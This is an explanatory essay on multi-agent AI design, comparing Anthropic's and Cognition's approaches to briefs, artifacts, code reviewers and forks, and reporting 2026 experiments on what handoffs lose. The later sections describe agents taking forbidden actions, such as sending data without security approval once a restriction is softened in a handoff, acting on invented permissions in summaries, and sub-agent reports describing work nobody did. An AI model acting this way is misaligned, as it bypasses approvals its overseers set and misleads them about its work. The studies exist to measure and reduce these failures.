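It is misleading to compare gains of three to five points with the 90.2% from 2025, which comes from a different evaluation. An agent that already scores 84% also can't improve by 90%. The last column is a better measure of what the team adds, and it shows that the advantage grew from one model to the next. Three models are too few to call this a trend, especially if Anthropic changed the setup between them. Still, stronger models haven't made the extra agents useless for search.

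### Artifacts in place of retellings

Anthropic uses Yan's phrase, "a game of telephone", to describe how agents retell findings in its own design. To reduce this retelling, it lets sub-agents write some results to storage as artifacts and return only a short reference. Any agent that needs the details can then open the original.

Giving each sub-agent its own context suits output that it can finish and hand over whole, such as code, a written report or a chart. It also saves tokens, because the orchestrator doesn't have to copy a long document through its own conversation.

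An artifact can preserve the findings and their sources, but it doesn't preserve the reasons for dropping other paths unless the sub-agent writes them down. Anthropic's prompt for sub-agents covers part of this with instructions to flag doubtful sources and report conflicting facts they can't reconcile. But it doesn't require sub-agents to mention the conflicts they do resolve.

Suppose one sub-agent finds two opening dates for a chip factory, 2026 in a trade magazine and 2028 in the company's latest filing. It decides that the magazine article predates a delay and saves "2028" with a link to the filing, but doesn't save its reasoning. Later, another agent comes across the magazine article and can't tell whether the first one rejected it or never saw it. It has to repeat the work, or it may mistakenly change the date to 2026.

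Anthropic's human testers noticed a similar problem in early agents, which consistently chose content farms (sites that produce pages to rank well in search engines) over better sources such as academic PDFs and personal blogs. A citation to a content farm doesn't show which better page the agent passed over. The testers found the pattern by looking at many answers, and Anthropic reduced it by adding guidance on source quality to the prompts.

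Anthropic's developers also needed more than the system's output to diagnose failures. When users complained that agents missed obvious information, the developers couldn't tell whether the cause was a bad query, a poor choice of source or a broken tool until they added full tracing in production. Tracing helps the people who maintain the system, but it doesn't put the missing reasons into the orchestrator's context while it is deciding what to do.

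### The limits Anthropic states

Anthropic and Yan disagree less than the titles of their posts suggest, and they give similar advice about coding, the kind of work Cognition does. Anthropic says that multi-agent systems are a poor fit, for now, where all agents need the same context or where the work has many dependencies. It gives coding as an example, because most coding tasks have fewer truly parallel parts than research does. It also says that the agents of 2025 were not yet good at coordinating and delegating in real time.

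The research system was also limited in 2025 because its orchestrator waited for each batch of sub-agents to finish before continuing. It couldn't steer them while they worked, they couldn't coordinate with each other, and one slow search could hold up the whole system.

Claude Code's orchestrator usually no longer waits for its sub-agents, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a newsletter article on Claude Opus 5, reports that Anthropic says the model delegates better without being told to. Better delegation should produce better briefs, but it doesn't remove dependencies between the parts of a task, which were Anthropic's more basic objection.

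### When isolation pays

By April 2026, Anthropic was recommending in *Building multi-agent systems* that teams start with a single agent. It reports that some teams spent months on elaborate multi-agent designs, then found that better prompts for one agent worked equally well. In Anthropic's tests, multi-agent systems typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as single agents for equivalent tasks. It sees consistent benefits from multiple agents when irrelevant material is crowding the context, when parts of the task can run in parallel, and when specialized agents can focus better or choose better among their tools.

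Anthropic illustrates the first situation with a customer support agent. When a customer reports that an order isn't working, the agent looks up the order. This adds more than 2,000 tokens of order details, past purchases and shipping information, which stay in the context while the agent tries to diagnose a technical fault. A separate lookup agent could instead read all of this and pass on only the 50 to 100 tokens the support agent needs.

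According to Anthropic, isolation works best when a subtask produces more than 1,000 tokens, when most of them are irrelevant to the main task, and when there are clear criteria for what to extract. The order lookup easily meets the first condition and probably the second, but the third is harder to meet. In Anthropic's sample code, the lookup agent is told only to extract "essential details" of the order, without being told the customer's problem. The support agent receives the order's status and purchase date. If the device fails because the customer bought the wrong power adapter with it, the clue is in the order history, but the lookup agent has no reason to report it.

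One more sentence in the brief would fix this case, but the case shows why the general rule is hard to apply. Anthropic's manual for Claude Code, *Create custom subagents*, recommends a sub-agent when a side task would flood the conversation with material the user won't refer to again. Someone has to predict that before the sub-agent has read the material. A wrong prediction would also do a lot of harm relative to the 2,000 tokens saved here, which are only 1% of a 200,000-token window. The argument for isolation is much stronger when the agent does dozens of lookups.

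For programming, Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* suggests sub-agents when a task requires exploring ten or more files or has at least three independent pieces. It advises against them for small tasks, several edits to the same file, and steps that depend on the full output of earlier ones.

Speed is a weaker reason to delegate than it may seem. Running sub-agents and tools in parallel cut the time Anthropic's research system took on complex queries by up to 90%, but that was relative to its own earlier version, which searched sequentially. *Building multi-agent systems* warns that a team of agents often takes longer overall than a single agent because it does much more computation, and says the main benefit is thoroughness. *The Orchestrator's Tax* argues that sub-agents are valuable for what they keep out of the orchestrator's context, not for their speed.

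### Dividing work by context

Anthropic's most useful advice for preserving the reasons behind decisions is to divide work by what each part needs to know. Teams often divide it by type instead, so one agent writes a feature, another tests it and a third reviews it. The tester then doesn't know why the first agent made its choices. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the sub-agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. Anthropic recommends having the agent that writes a feature also write its tests. A separate agent can still run the tests and report the results, because that doesn't require knowing how the code was developed.

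The company's advice on splitting work by stage isn't entirely consistent. *Building multi-agent systems* lists planning, implementing and testing the same feature among the jobs that share too much context to split, but the guide for Claude Code recommends a chain of sub-agents for designing, implementing and testing, on the grounds that each stage benefits from focus. A later stage needs less history if the earlier one hands over a complete specification. But a specification normally records only the designer's choices, so an implementer who runs into a problem may not know which alternatives the designer already rejected.

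Anthropic would allow splitting work between components that have a clean interface. The billing service seemed to have one until the late fee exposed a hidden dependency. The rule is sound, but applying it requires knowing where such dependencies are.

Even when the work is divided well at the start, sub-agents can discover that their tasks depend on each other. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives the example of a code review in which a security sub-agent finds an authentication flaw that matters to a sub-agent studying the architecture. The second sub-agent learns of the flaw only if the orchestrator recognizes the connection and passes the finding on. After several such handoffs, Anthropic says, critical details are often "lost or summarized away". A store that all agents can read and write lets them share findings directly, though they may then duplicate work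 or keep reacting to each other's notes without making progress. Anthropic still recommends starting with an orchestrator and sub-agents for most uses.

### Cheaper readers

A newer argument for separate contexts is that different models can do the reading and the thinking. *Coordinator pattern* (Abrams, 2026), a tutorial on Anthropic's platform, tested this with a question about the ten largest national parks in the contiguous United States. The agents had to find each park's entrance fee and reservation rules and verify all twenty facts on official pages. Claude Fable 5 planned the work and wrote the answer without any web tools, while sub-agents running the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 did the reading. Abrams compared this team with a single Fable 5 agent instructed to check every fact against two sources.

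The team and the single agent read about the same amount, but the team was about 2.5 times cheaper and 3 times faster. It saved money mainly because 84% to 98% of its input tokens went to the cheaper model. The saving also depends on how much checking is required. When Abrams let the single agent decide how much to check, it read far less and cost less than the team.

Both versions also listed the parks from memory and wrongly put Kings Canyon in tenth place, which belongs to Great Smoky Mountains. The sub-agents carefully verified the facts for the parks in their briefs, but nobody had asked them to verify the list. Isolation didn't cause the error, since the single agent made it with the full context, but a sub-agent that sees only one park can't notice that the list is wrong.

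Abrams warns against using a cheap reader for raw material that needs expert judgment, as in a subtle document analysis, because it may leave what mattered out of its summary. Giving it fees and reservation rules to read is much safer, since the orchestrator can predict what a useful report will contain.

An October 2026 entry in *Articles*, Anthropic's listing of its posts, advises developers that using fewer sub-agents, and giving the main agent context and tools as it needs them, can improve quality while cutting cost and delay. A November entry, however, describes a much larger team, in which 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 with a shared database reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Formal proof is unusually well suited to a large team because a computer can check each agent's lemma without a record of how the agent found it or what it tried first.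 Other agents can then safely build on the lemma even if the reasoning behind it never leaves the first agent's context.

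## The case for many advisers and one writer

Any number of agents can read a file at once without affecting each other, but if two of them edit it, someone has to combine the edits. Within days of the June 2025 posts by Yan and Anthropic, LangChain (2025), which makes software for building agents, used this difference to explain why they disagreed. LangChain argues that reading is easier to do in parallel than writing. Anthropic's research system mostly reads, while Cognition's Devin mostly writes code.

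Agents that write in parallel have to share the relevant context and then merge their output into something coherent. Agents that only read can leave all the writing to one agent, as Anthropic's system does with its final answer. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) distinguishes research sub-agents, which have no side effects on their shared environment, from coding agents, which can conflict when they change the same repository.

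Agents writing in parallel can make conflicting choices without any agent seeing both. If advisers report to a single writer instead, their reports all arrive in its context window, so it at least has a chance to notice a contradiction.

Despite its doubts about multi-agent systems, Cognition trained two models, SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini, to run many code searches in parallel inside a sub-agent called Fast Context. Cognition says the models find relevant code as well as frontier coding models do, in about a tenth of the time.

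### Readers make decisions too

LangChain concedes that reading also involves implicit decisions, and claims only that conflicting writes usually do far more harm. Suppose an orchestrator asks a sub-agent how the billing code stores times. The sub-agent finds UTC nearly everywhere and local time in one old refunds table. It decides that the table is a leftover and reports that times are in UTC. The orchestrator could still catch the mistake by checking the refunds table, but the report gives it no reason to do so before it writes the refund code.

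If two readers disagree, the orchestrator has a reason to look, but the reports may not show which reader is right. Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* describes a system for investigating security alerts. A Director agent asks questions, several Experts search the logs, and a Critic scores their findings. One alert was about a kernel module being loaded, which is code that runs in the core of an operating system. An Expert retrieved 6,046 events and worked out that a developer had only installed a package. Another analyst failed to find the process behind the activity because it searched with the wrong field name.

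When an Expert reports that it found nothing, there may have been nothing to find, or it may have searched badly. The Critic could tell which because Slack lets it inspect every tool call the Expert made and the result. Slack also gives the Critic rules for combining findings into one timeline. For example, if two findings give different times for an event, the Critic keeps the one with stronger evidence, so it chooses a log entry over an inferred time.

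Across 170,000 findings, the Critic rated about 26% as less than plausible, including 15% where the Expert had no evidence or had misread it. These are Slack's own production figures, with a model as the judge and no control group, so they don't show that separate contexts made the Experts worse. But if the Critic is even roughly right, an orchestrator that accepted its sub-agents' findings without checking them would take in a lot of bad information.

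### Yan's revised position

Yan published *Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working* on 22 April 2026, ten months after advising developers not to build multi-agent systems. Cognition says Yan now accepts a narrower class of these systems, in which "agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded". In this single-writer design, several agents can read, advise or review, but only one changes the shared work.

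Part of the motive was practical. According to ZenML, use of Devin had grown about eightfold in six months even among Cognition's most conservative business customers. Users were running several agents at once and couldn't keep up with managing them and reviewing their code. The best models were also getting more expensive, which was a reason to use them for only part of a job.

Yan thinks the models have also changed. In Latent Space's *The Age of Async Agents*, a podcast interview recorded shortly before the post, Yan said that Devin now sometimes tells users they are wrong. Two agents that have seen different information need this ability to work out which of them is right, because an agent that always gives in adds nothing. Yan was less impressed by sub-agents that find files, which save context but which Yan considers closer to tool calls than to collaborators.

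### Reviewing code without the coder's reasons

In Cognition's most surprising pattern, Devin writes a change and a separate agent, Devin Review, checks it. ZenML reports that the reviewer catches an average of two bugs per pull request (a proposed set of code changes). About 58% of these bugs are severe, such as logic errors, missed edge cases and security holes. The two agents often go through several rounds, and the reviewer finds new bugs each time.

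The reviewer starts with only the code change, without the user's request or any of Devin's history, and reads whatever other code it needs from scratch. This deliberately breaks Yan's rule about sharing full transcripts. The rule makes sense for agents whose work has to fit together, but a reviewer doesn't add code to the program, and it is useful because it disagrees.

In the billing example, suppose sub-agent A had explained that it used UTC to match the existing payment table. A reviewer that reads this explanation will probably check whether the code matches the payment table, and find that it does. A reviewer that hasn't read the explanation has to work out what a UTC deadline means for a customer, which might lead it to the code that prints the invoice. Slack's engineers have a similar worry that sharing too much among their own agents "encourages confirmation bias".

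Withholding the request also lets the reviewer question what the user asked for. If the user asked for an insecure way of storing passwords, Devin may have treated that as settled hours ago, while the reviewer sees only insecure code. But a reviewer without the request can't tell when something the user asked for is missing. If the user wanted a three-day grace period before the late fee and Devin forgot it, the code may still be consistent, and the reviewer will have nothing to object to.

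The reviewer may see some of the reasoning anyway. Yan told Latent Space that Claude Opus 4.7 tends to write long comments above its functions explaining why it chose an approach and rejected the alternatives. Those comments are part of the code change and would help a later maintainer, but they could bias a reviewer in the way Cognition is trying to avoid.

### Context rot

Cognition's other reason for a clean start is context rot, the tendency of models to make worse decisions as their context gets longer, even when the window has plenty of room left. After hours of work, Devin's context is mostly clutter, while the reviewer's holds only the change and the code it opened.

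Part of the explanation is in how attention works, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. A component called an attention head gives each token $i$ a score $s_i$ for its relevance to the current step, then converts the scores into weights:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j}}$$

Attention weights always add up to 1, so each extra token takes a little weight from the others. If one crucial token scores 8 and the rest score 0, the crucial token gets about 37% of the weight among 5,000 others, but only about 3% among 100,000. This example helps explain why long contexts are hard, but it can't be used to predict how much worse a given model will get, because real models have many attention heads and learn to score relevant text much higher than noise.

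Long contexts may reduce output quality less than they used to. In an interview published by Anthropic, Cognition describes this decline in quality as a main failure of models before the current frontier ones. If the decline is now smaller, the case for a reviewer with a clean context depends more on the reviewer's independence from the coder's reasoning.

### How well does a clean start work?

Cognition's numbers can't settle this, because the company measured its own product without a control group. Nobody reviewed the same pull requests with Devin's full history to see whether that caught fewer bugs or more. The count would also rise if Devin wrote worse code. The severity figure probably reflects the product's own grading, since the bug catcher labels what it finds, according to Cognition's documentation. DoorDash, the delivery company, points out in describing its own benchmark for AI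 reviewers that production records of which comments programmers accepted can't show the bugs a reviewer missed.

In a controlled test for *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work, including code and technical documents, and compared four ways of reviewing them. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of a reviewer's findings that are real errors with the share of real errors it finds.

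| Reviewer | F1 |
| :- | -: |
| New session without the production history | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 27.1% |
| Sub-agent that received context | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% |

Review in a new session clearly beat a second review in the original session. Its lead over the sub-agent with context is suggestive but just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057), and its lead over a single review in the original session could easily be chance. The first version of Song's paper reported advantages over both the sub-agent and the single review, but those came from the first of three runs.

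This weakly supports withholding the history, though the test may understate the benefit. Song planted the errors, so they didn't result from the reasoning in the production session. When a coder makes its own mistake, its history often contains an argument for that mistake, which could mislead a reviewer.

Cognition also assumes that a model can review its own work well if the coder and reviewer have different contexts. It argues that an agent, unlike a human programmer, has no ego invested in its code, so the coder and reviewer share only the bias that comes from their training, which Cognition takes to be good. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) compares a model reviewing its own answers with a reviewer from a different model family, and gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

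| | Self-review | Reviewer from another family |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Rejections that led to a repair | 15% | 43% |
| Rejections that changed nothing | 41% | 14% |
| Rejections per useful repair | 6.6 | 2.3 |

Self-review detected more errors, but because it rejected many answers, including 35% of the correct ones. Only the outside reviewer significantly improved accuracy.

### Why the coder filters the findings

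A reviewer that doesn't know what the user asked for will object to things the user wanted. Suppose the company's contracts set all deadlines in UTC, and the user has told Devin this. The reviewer sees that customers in Auckland have a deadline in the early afternoon and reports a bug. If Devin acted on the report, it would break the contracts. The right response may be to keep the UTC deadline and print the time zone on the invoice, but only an agent that knows about the contracts can work that out.

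Devin therefore decides which findings to act on, based on the user's instructions and its own earlier decisions. According to ZenML, this keeps it from disobeying the user, taking on work outside the task, or getting stuck in a loop with the reviewer. Cognition found that current models make reasonable judgments here if their prompts specifically cover the problem. Yan told Latent Space that Cognition also worked on improving the reviewer's comments, so that Devin has fewer bad ones to reject.

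In the self-review experiment, the reviewer wrongly rejected 18 correct answers. The model that had written them left 15 (83%) unchanged and revised the other three, and all three revisions were wrong. The damage stayed low mainly because the model ignored most of the false rejections, so an unfiltered review could have done more harm. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* calls this inertia, which differs from good judgment because a model that ignores most criticism is also likely to ignore some that is correct.

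Filtering brings back some of the problems that the clean reviewer was meant to avoid. Devin judges the findings with the same long context, and the same bias toward its earlier reasoning, that may have produced the bug. Compaction makes this worse because summaries often drop users' instructions about what to leave alone, and Devin needs those instructions to reject unwanted fixes. A human reading the pull request can still step in, but would need to know which findings Devin dismissed and why.

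### Asking a stronger model

In the second pattern, which Cognition calls the "smart friend", a fast, cheap model does the work and can consult an expensive one. Cognition first tried this in October 2025. Its own SWE-1.5, which generates 950 tokens per second, was the main model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the adviser. SWE-1.5 called Sonnet 4.5 as a tool and decided when to call it.

That decision is the weak point because the model has to recognize that a problem is too hard for it. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* had already listed awareness of their own limits among the skills that agents lacked in 2025. Cognition's remedies include making the cheap model ask for advice at least once per task, training it to judge difficulty better, and giving it fixed rules, such as always asking about merge conflicts.

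The cheap model also has to select what to send the adviser. Cognition got most of the benefit by passing on a fork of the entire context and encouraging broad questions such as "what should I do?" Sending only part of the context would have required the cheap model to identify the relevant facts, and a model that could do that might not have needed help. A narrow question has a similar flaw because it is based on a guess about where the problem lies. If SWE-1.5 sends a question about how to convert a date to UTC, a good answer won't reveal that the invoice should show local time.

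Even the full context contains only what the cheap model has looked at. If that model never opened an important file, the adviser tends to guess what the file contains. Cognition had to tune the adviser to name the file instead and tell the cheap model to read it and ask again. Having the adviser raise problems it hadn't been asked about also helped.

The first version still fell short because, according to Cognition, SWE-1.5 was too far behind Sonnet 4.5 at knowing when to ask and what to ask, the skills the arrangement depends on. It saved time and money, but the weaker model limited the quality of the work. SWE-1.6 did better but still wasn't good enough, and Cognition now considers this a problem to solve through training rather than prompting.

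The pattern worked better when both models were strong. Cognition ran Claude and GPT models together in production and reports gains in tricky cases, though it gives no figures. The choice between them depends on which is better at the task, such as debugging or writing tests, and that seems easier to judge than a model's own limits. But pairing two frontier models gives up most of the savings that motivated the idea.

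Cognition later reversed the arrangement in a product called Devin Fusion. Cognition says a frontier model makes the plan and gives well-defined sub-tasks to a cheaper "sidekick", which also looks things up and skims sources. The stronger model decides when to delegate, so the cheaper one no longer has to detect when a task is too hard for it. The sidekick keeps its own context throughout the session. ZenML's *Multi-Model Routing for Cost-Efficient AI Code Generation* explains that this avoids expensive cache misses, which happen when a session switches models and the new one has to process the history without the discount for text it has recently read.

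Yan said at a 2026 conference (AI Engineer, 2026) that Fusion cuts the cost of work at the level of Claude Fable by 40%, which is again Cognition's measurement of its own product. The drawback is that Fusion goes back to using briefs, so the sidekick has to rely on the frontier model to tell it what matters. If the sidekick writes code as well as looking things up, it also makes implicit decisions of its own.

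### Child agents that write code

The third pattern is the hardest to reconcile with a single writer. Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) describes a manager Devin that divides a large job, such as a feature that takes ten pull requests, among child Devins that work in parallel. Each child has its own virtual machine, a clean context and a narrow task. The manager monitors progress, resolves conflicts and compiles the results. It can also message or stop a child during its work, and read the child's full transcript afterwards.

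Some of Cognition's suggested uses are reading jobs, such as checking every page of an application in a new color scheme. But others have several child agents change code at once, which makes each of them a writer by any ordinary definition. Examples include refactoring a codebase in independent batches and replacing one icon library with another.

"Single-threaded" can then mean only that each part has one writer and that one agent controls how the parts fit together. In the icon example, Cognition's suggested prompt tells Devin to create reusable instructions for the pieces of the migration before starting the children. If those instructions list the new icon that replaces each old one, one agent has made the shared decision once, before the children write in parallel. The children still make their own choices about anything the instructions don't cover.

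Separate machines stop one child from overwriting another's files or breaking its tests, but two children can still write incompatible code, and the conflict appears only when the manager combines their work. Some conflicts don't appear even then. Duplicate implementations of the same feature, for example, can all merge cleanly and pass their tests. Yan told Latent Space about an experiment in which Cognition's staff built products with AI, merging every change automatically and reviewing none of the code. After about two weeks, changing the color of one button could mean finding ten separate implementations of it, some slightly different.

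Cognition tried letting Devins message each other freely and create new ones, and Yan said the result was chaotic. The company now calls unstructured swarms "mostly a distraction" and keeps the manager in charge. Yan also reported surprising success with a single Devin, which managed its own context long enough to rebuild a Windows-like operating system. The demonstration included no comparison with a managed team, but it weakens the assumption that large jobs need a manager.

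Making the managed team feel as coherent as one agent took more work than Cognition expected, and the company says it is still improving the team's coherence. One open problem is how to pass context between agents without overloading the recipient. Another is how a child can report a discovery that should change what its siblings are doing. If one child finds that the new library has no icon for "archive", it has to recognize that this affects its siblings too and tell the manager, who has to tell them before each picks a different substitute.

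## How much the brief and the report leave out

The report that the "archive" icon is missing has to be passed on in several new briefs, and the report or any of the briefs can leave it out. Several experiments from 2026 measure how much these short texts lose, and one tests whether passing on the whole history works better. In these experiments, briefs drop or soften details, while reports also describe work that nobody did.

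### Nothing, everything or a selection

*AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three amounts of context in a brief. The orchestrator in this system can only delegate or give the final answer, and each delegation consists of an instruction, some context, a set of tools and a model. The researchers varied the context and kept the sub-agent's model, tools and system prompt the same. In one version the sub-agent received only the instruction, and in another it inherited all of the orchestrator's context. In the normal version, the orchestrator selected and compressed the parts of its history that it judged relevant.

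The test used 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. GAIA sorts its questions into three levels of difficulty.

| Context in the brief | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Total from the levels | Published average |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| None | 17 of 19 | 22 of 27 | 3 of 4 | 42 of 50 (84%) | 86% |
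| Everything | 18 of 19 | 21 of 27 | 3 of 4 | 42 of 50 (84%) | 84% |
| Selected by the orchestrator | 19 of 19 | 24 of 27 | 3 of 4 | 46 of 50 (92%) | 96% |

The published averages don't match the scores for each level, which average 84%, 84% and 92%. Selected context did best on either set of figures. Ruan and colleagues explain that sub-agents without context lacked critical results and fine-grained clues from earlier steps, while those with full context had to handle irrelevant material that made their long contexts worse.

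That explanation is plausible, but the selection's lead is four questions out of 50, which could easily be chance. The full-context version also passed on the orchestrator's whole history, not the full transcripts that Yan wants agents to share. The orchestrator does no work itself, so its history consists mostly of its own briefs and the condensed results that a separate model writes from each sub-agent's working.

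*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives a way to separate the two costs that this experiment mixes together. It measures performance by log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of success, so a higher number is worse. Let $G_H$ be the log-loss on a piece of work when the agent starts from the full history, and $G_M$ the log-loss when it starts from a summary. The longer history also makes each step a little more likely to fail, and $A$ stands for the total extra loss this causes. The cost of the handoff itself is then

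$$h = G_M - G_H + A$$

Rearranging gives $G_M - G_H = h - A$, so the summary does better whenever $A$ is larger than $h$. The model assumes that $h$ is never negative, so a summary could never beat the full history if length did not hurt performance. Yan argues that $h$ is large, and Anthropic argues that $A$ is. These claims are compatible, and which design does better depends on the task and the language model.

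Applying the definitions loosely to the GAIA scores gives $G_M = -\ln 0.92 = 0.083$ and $G_H = -\ln 0.84 = 0.174$. If the gap is real, the benefit of the shorter context exceeded the harm from the missing information by about 0.09. The scores can't show whether both effects were tiny or both were large.

### One missing field name

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring the loss itself by following one detail through the handoff. The benchmark asks a model to build a working AI agent for a simulated business, such as one that checks documents for breaches of company policy. In the researchers' own harness, the orchestrator interviews a simulated customer and has the exact format of the incoming data. It then delegates the coding to a sub-agent, which receives only what the orchestrator writes in two text fields, "task" and "context". Each call starts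 a new conversation, but files in the workspace remain.

A program can only read attached documents from a field called `file_data`. In one build, Claude Opus 4.8 described the document text in its brief as "whatever is in the input". The sub-agent guessed three other field names, so the finished agent never read the contract it had to review, and the build scored 0.37. In another build of the same task, the brief included an instruction to decode the "file data", and the build scored 0.50.

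A field name is easy to audit because it either appears in a text or doesn't. The researchers checked 292 builds by seven models and sorted the failures by cause:

- The orchestrator never obtained the detail.
- The orchestrator had it, but no brief contained it. This is a handoff loss.
- A brief contained it, and the sub-agent still got it wrong.

Handoff losses affected 29 of the 292 builds, or about 10%. All 29 involved attachments, which only three of the seven tasks use, so the rate on those tasks was 29 of 126, or 23%. Of the 29 losses, 24 were in the 42 builds of the compliance task described above. A task about customer calls had only one in 42 builds, probably because its written specification already includes the name `file_data`.

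The true rate of handoff loss is probably higher. If the orchestrator passed the name on only after the sub-agent had written the code, the audit counted this as the sub-agent's mistake. The audit also covers only the data format. An orchestrator can also leave out a business rule, a customer's answer or a test condition, and these are much harder to search for because they have no fixed wording.

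On the compliance task, builds with a handoff loss scored 0.18 on average and the rest scored 0.44. Losing the field must do some harm, since an agent can't review a document it can't read. But the 0.26 gap probably overstates that harm, because stronger models lost the field less often and would probably have scored higher anyway. Each model made six compliance builds, so Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, which never lost the field, supplied 12 of the 18 builds behind the 0.44 average. GPT-OSS-120B lost it in 8 of its 18 builds with attachments. A cleaner test would be to add the missing name to the failed briefs and run the same models again.

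The results also suggest that the strongest models have little trouble passing on a detail this explicit. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost the field in 4 of 18 builds, but neither failed to read attachments in Claude Code or Codex, where the agent that writes the code can read the specification file itself. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give their sub-agent the same file. This artifact approach works here because the orchestrator no longer has to recognize that one field name matters.

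The delegating harness had no consistent disadvantage for Opus 5. The model scored 55.7% in that harness and 51.7% in Claude Code. When the researchers added a step in which the model tests and improves its own work, it scored 44.7% in the delegating harness and 59.1% in Claude Code. Handoffs can't explain both results, and Claude Code used about twice as many tokens in the second comparison.

### When a requirement turns into advice

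A brief can mention a fact but make it seem unimportant. Suppose a company wants to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline, but the security team hasn't approved it. The brief calls approval a formality that can follow later. The next agent notes that approval is missing and sends the summary anyway.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented office tasks about restricted documents, data exports and similar requests. One model call reviewed the full record and identified the restriction, a second wrote the handoff, and a third chose an action without seeing the full policy. In all 1,296 trials of the main experiment, the reviewer found the restriction and nobody granted permission later, so if the restriction was missing or weaker in the handoff, the second call had dropped or weakened it.

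A complete handoff specified that the action must stop, what has to happen first, who can approve it, and what the agent may do in the meantime. The study compared five ways of transforming this information with controls that used the same tasks and models but stated the restriction directly in the handoff. The table shows the main variants.

| Handoff | What it did to the restriction | Vanished or weakened | Agent chose the forbidden action |
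| :- | :- | -: | -: |
| Control | Stated it directly | 0% | 0% |
| Compression over several steps | Shortened it repeatedly | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compression with the fields kept | Shortened it but kept the structure | 27.8% | 0% |
| Ownership deferral | Left the approval for a later agent to settle | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Convergence | Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Plan assimilation | Treated the stop as a change to an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
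| Precedent substitution | Cited a similar earlier case | 38.3% | 24.2% |

Compression damaged the most handoffs, but deferral led to about twice as many forbidden actions. Perhaps an agent with an obvious gap in its instructions stays cautious, while one told that someone will settle the approval later can use that to justify proceeding.

These figures show what rewording can do under conditions the researchers designed to put pressure on the restriction, so they don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use. The researchers also told the last agent to treat the handoff as authoritative and caveats as non-blocking, so a restriction that had become a caveat was bound to lose most of its force. Across all conditions, including the controls, the share of damaged handoffs in the main experiment varied widely by model, from 16% for Qwen3.5-397B to 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro without its thinking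 mode.

Restoring the prohibition also worked much better than restoring the reason for it. When Sun and colleagues added only a stop label to damaged handoffs, forbidden actions fell from 81% to zero. When they added only the unmet condition, such as "approval is missing", forbidden actions fell only to 73%. The last agent needed to know that the missing approval meant it had to stop. The label alone isn't a full repair either, because a later agent can't learn from it when the restriction ends.

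An agent can also behave well despite a bad handoff. When agents were told to check authorization before acting, they chose the forbidden action in 1.6% of runs, down from 85%, although their handoffs were identical. A developer who looks only at outcomes would conclude that the handoff worked, but another agent that received the same text without the instruction could still send the summary.

Handoffs can add rules as well as lose them. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, examined the summaries that agents write for themselves during compaction. For two open-weight models, 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries contained a restriction that the record didn't support, and 0.1% and 1.3% contained an unsupported permission. False permissions are rare but can lead to unauthorized actions. When Chu replaced them with neutral filler and reran the next stage, these actions fell from 24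 to 7 in 120 runs. A later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs. A sub-agent would struggle to notice the same mistake in a brief because it can't compare the brief with the orchestrator's conversation.

### Copying the conversation instead

A fork deals with these problems by making the brief much less important. In Claude Code, it copies the orchestrator's system prompt, tools, model and entire message history. If the exact field name or the missing approval is still in that history, the fork has it even when the brief omits it, but the fork doesn't receive anything that compaction has already removed.

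LangChain added forks to Deep Agents, its framework for building agents, in September 2026. Bengre and Curme (2026) explain how forks work in *Organizing Context in a Multi-Agent Harness*. The program copies the orchestrator's state and removes the tool call that started the fork. It then adds the task from that call as a user message, with a standard note explaining the fork's new role. Because the fork already has the orchestrator's context, the brief can be very short. An orchestrator that has traced an error to a timeout can ask a fork to update the retry logic "based on the timeout issue we identified". A fresh sub-agent wouldn't know what the issue was, and would have to repeat the investigation or rely on the orchestrator to describe it.

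A fork's first request begins with a copy of the orchestrator's history. The model provider has already processed that history, so the request can reuse the stored computation, called a prompt cache, at a discount. According to Anthropic, a fork therefore costs less than a fresh sub-agent for tasks that need the same context.

To see why the condition at the end matters, suppose the history is 100,000 tokens long, the sub-agent makes 20 model calls, and a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one. These figures are invented and leave out the new text each agent adds as it works.

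| Sub-agent | Calculation | Cost in new tokens |
| :- | :- | -: |
| Fork with the whole history | 20 × 100,000 × 0.1 | 200,000 |
| Fresh, but has to load the same 100,000 tokens | 100,000 + 19 × 100,000 × 0.1 | 290,000 |
| Fresh, and needs only 30,000 tokens of files | 30,000 + 19 × 30,000 × 0.1 | 87,000 |

The fork saves money if the sub-agent would otherwise have to gather the same material, but wastes it if most of the history is irrelevant. For this reason, Bengre and Curme recommend fresh contexts for sub-agents that research separate questions in parallel. Like Cognition, they also prefer a fresh context for reviewers.

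The discount doesn't free any space in the context window. In a 200,000-token window, the copied history leaves the fork only 100,000 tokens for its own work, and the fork has to find what it needs among everything the orchestrator has read. In the GAIA test, sub-agents that inherited the whole context did no better than those that inherited none of it. The history in that test was mostly condensed results. Inheriting a coding session full of file contents could help or hurt, because it contains more that a sub-agent might need but also more clutter.

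A fork also changes only what the main agent passes to the sub-agent. In the notation used for RobotUse, the sub-agent's local history $h^{(i)}$ begins with a copy of the main history $H_i$, but the function $\rho$, which turns the local history into a report, stays the same. Both Claude Code and Deep Agents return only the fork's final message, not its tool calls or intermediate reasoning. This is deliberate, since returning all the intermediate work would defeat the purpose of delegating.

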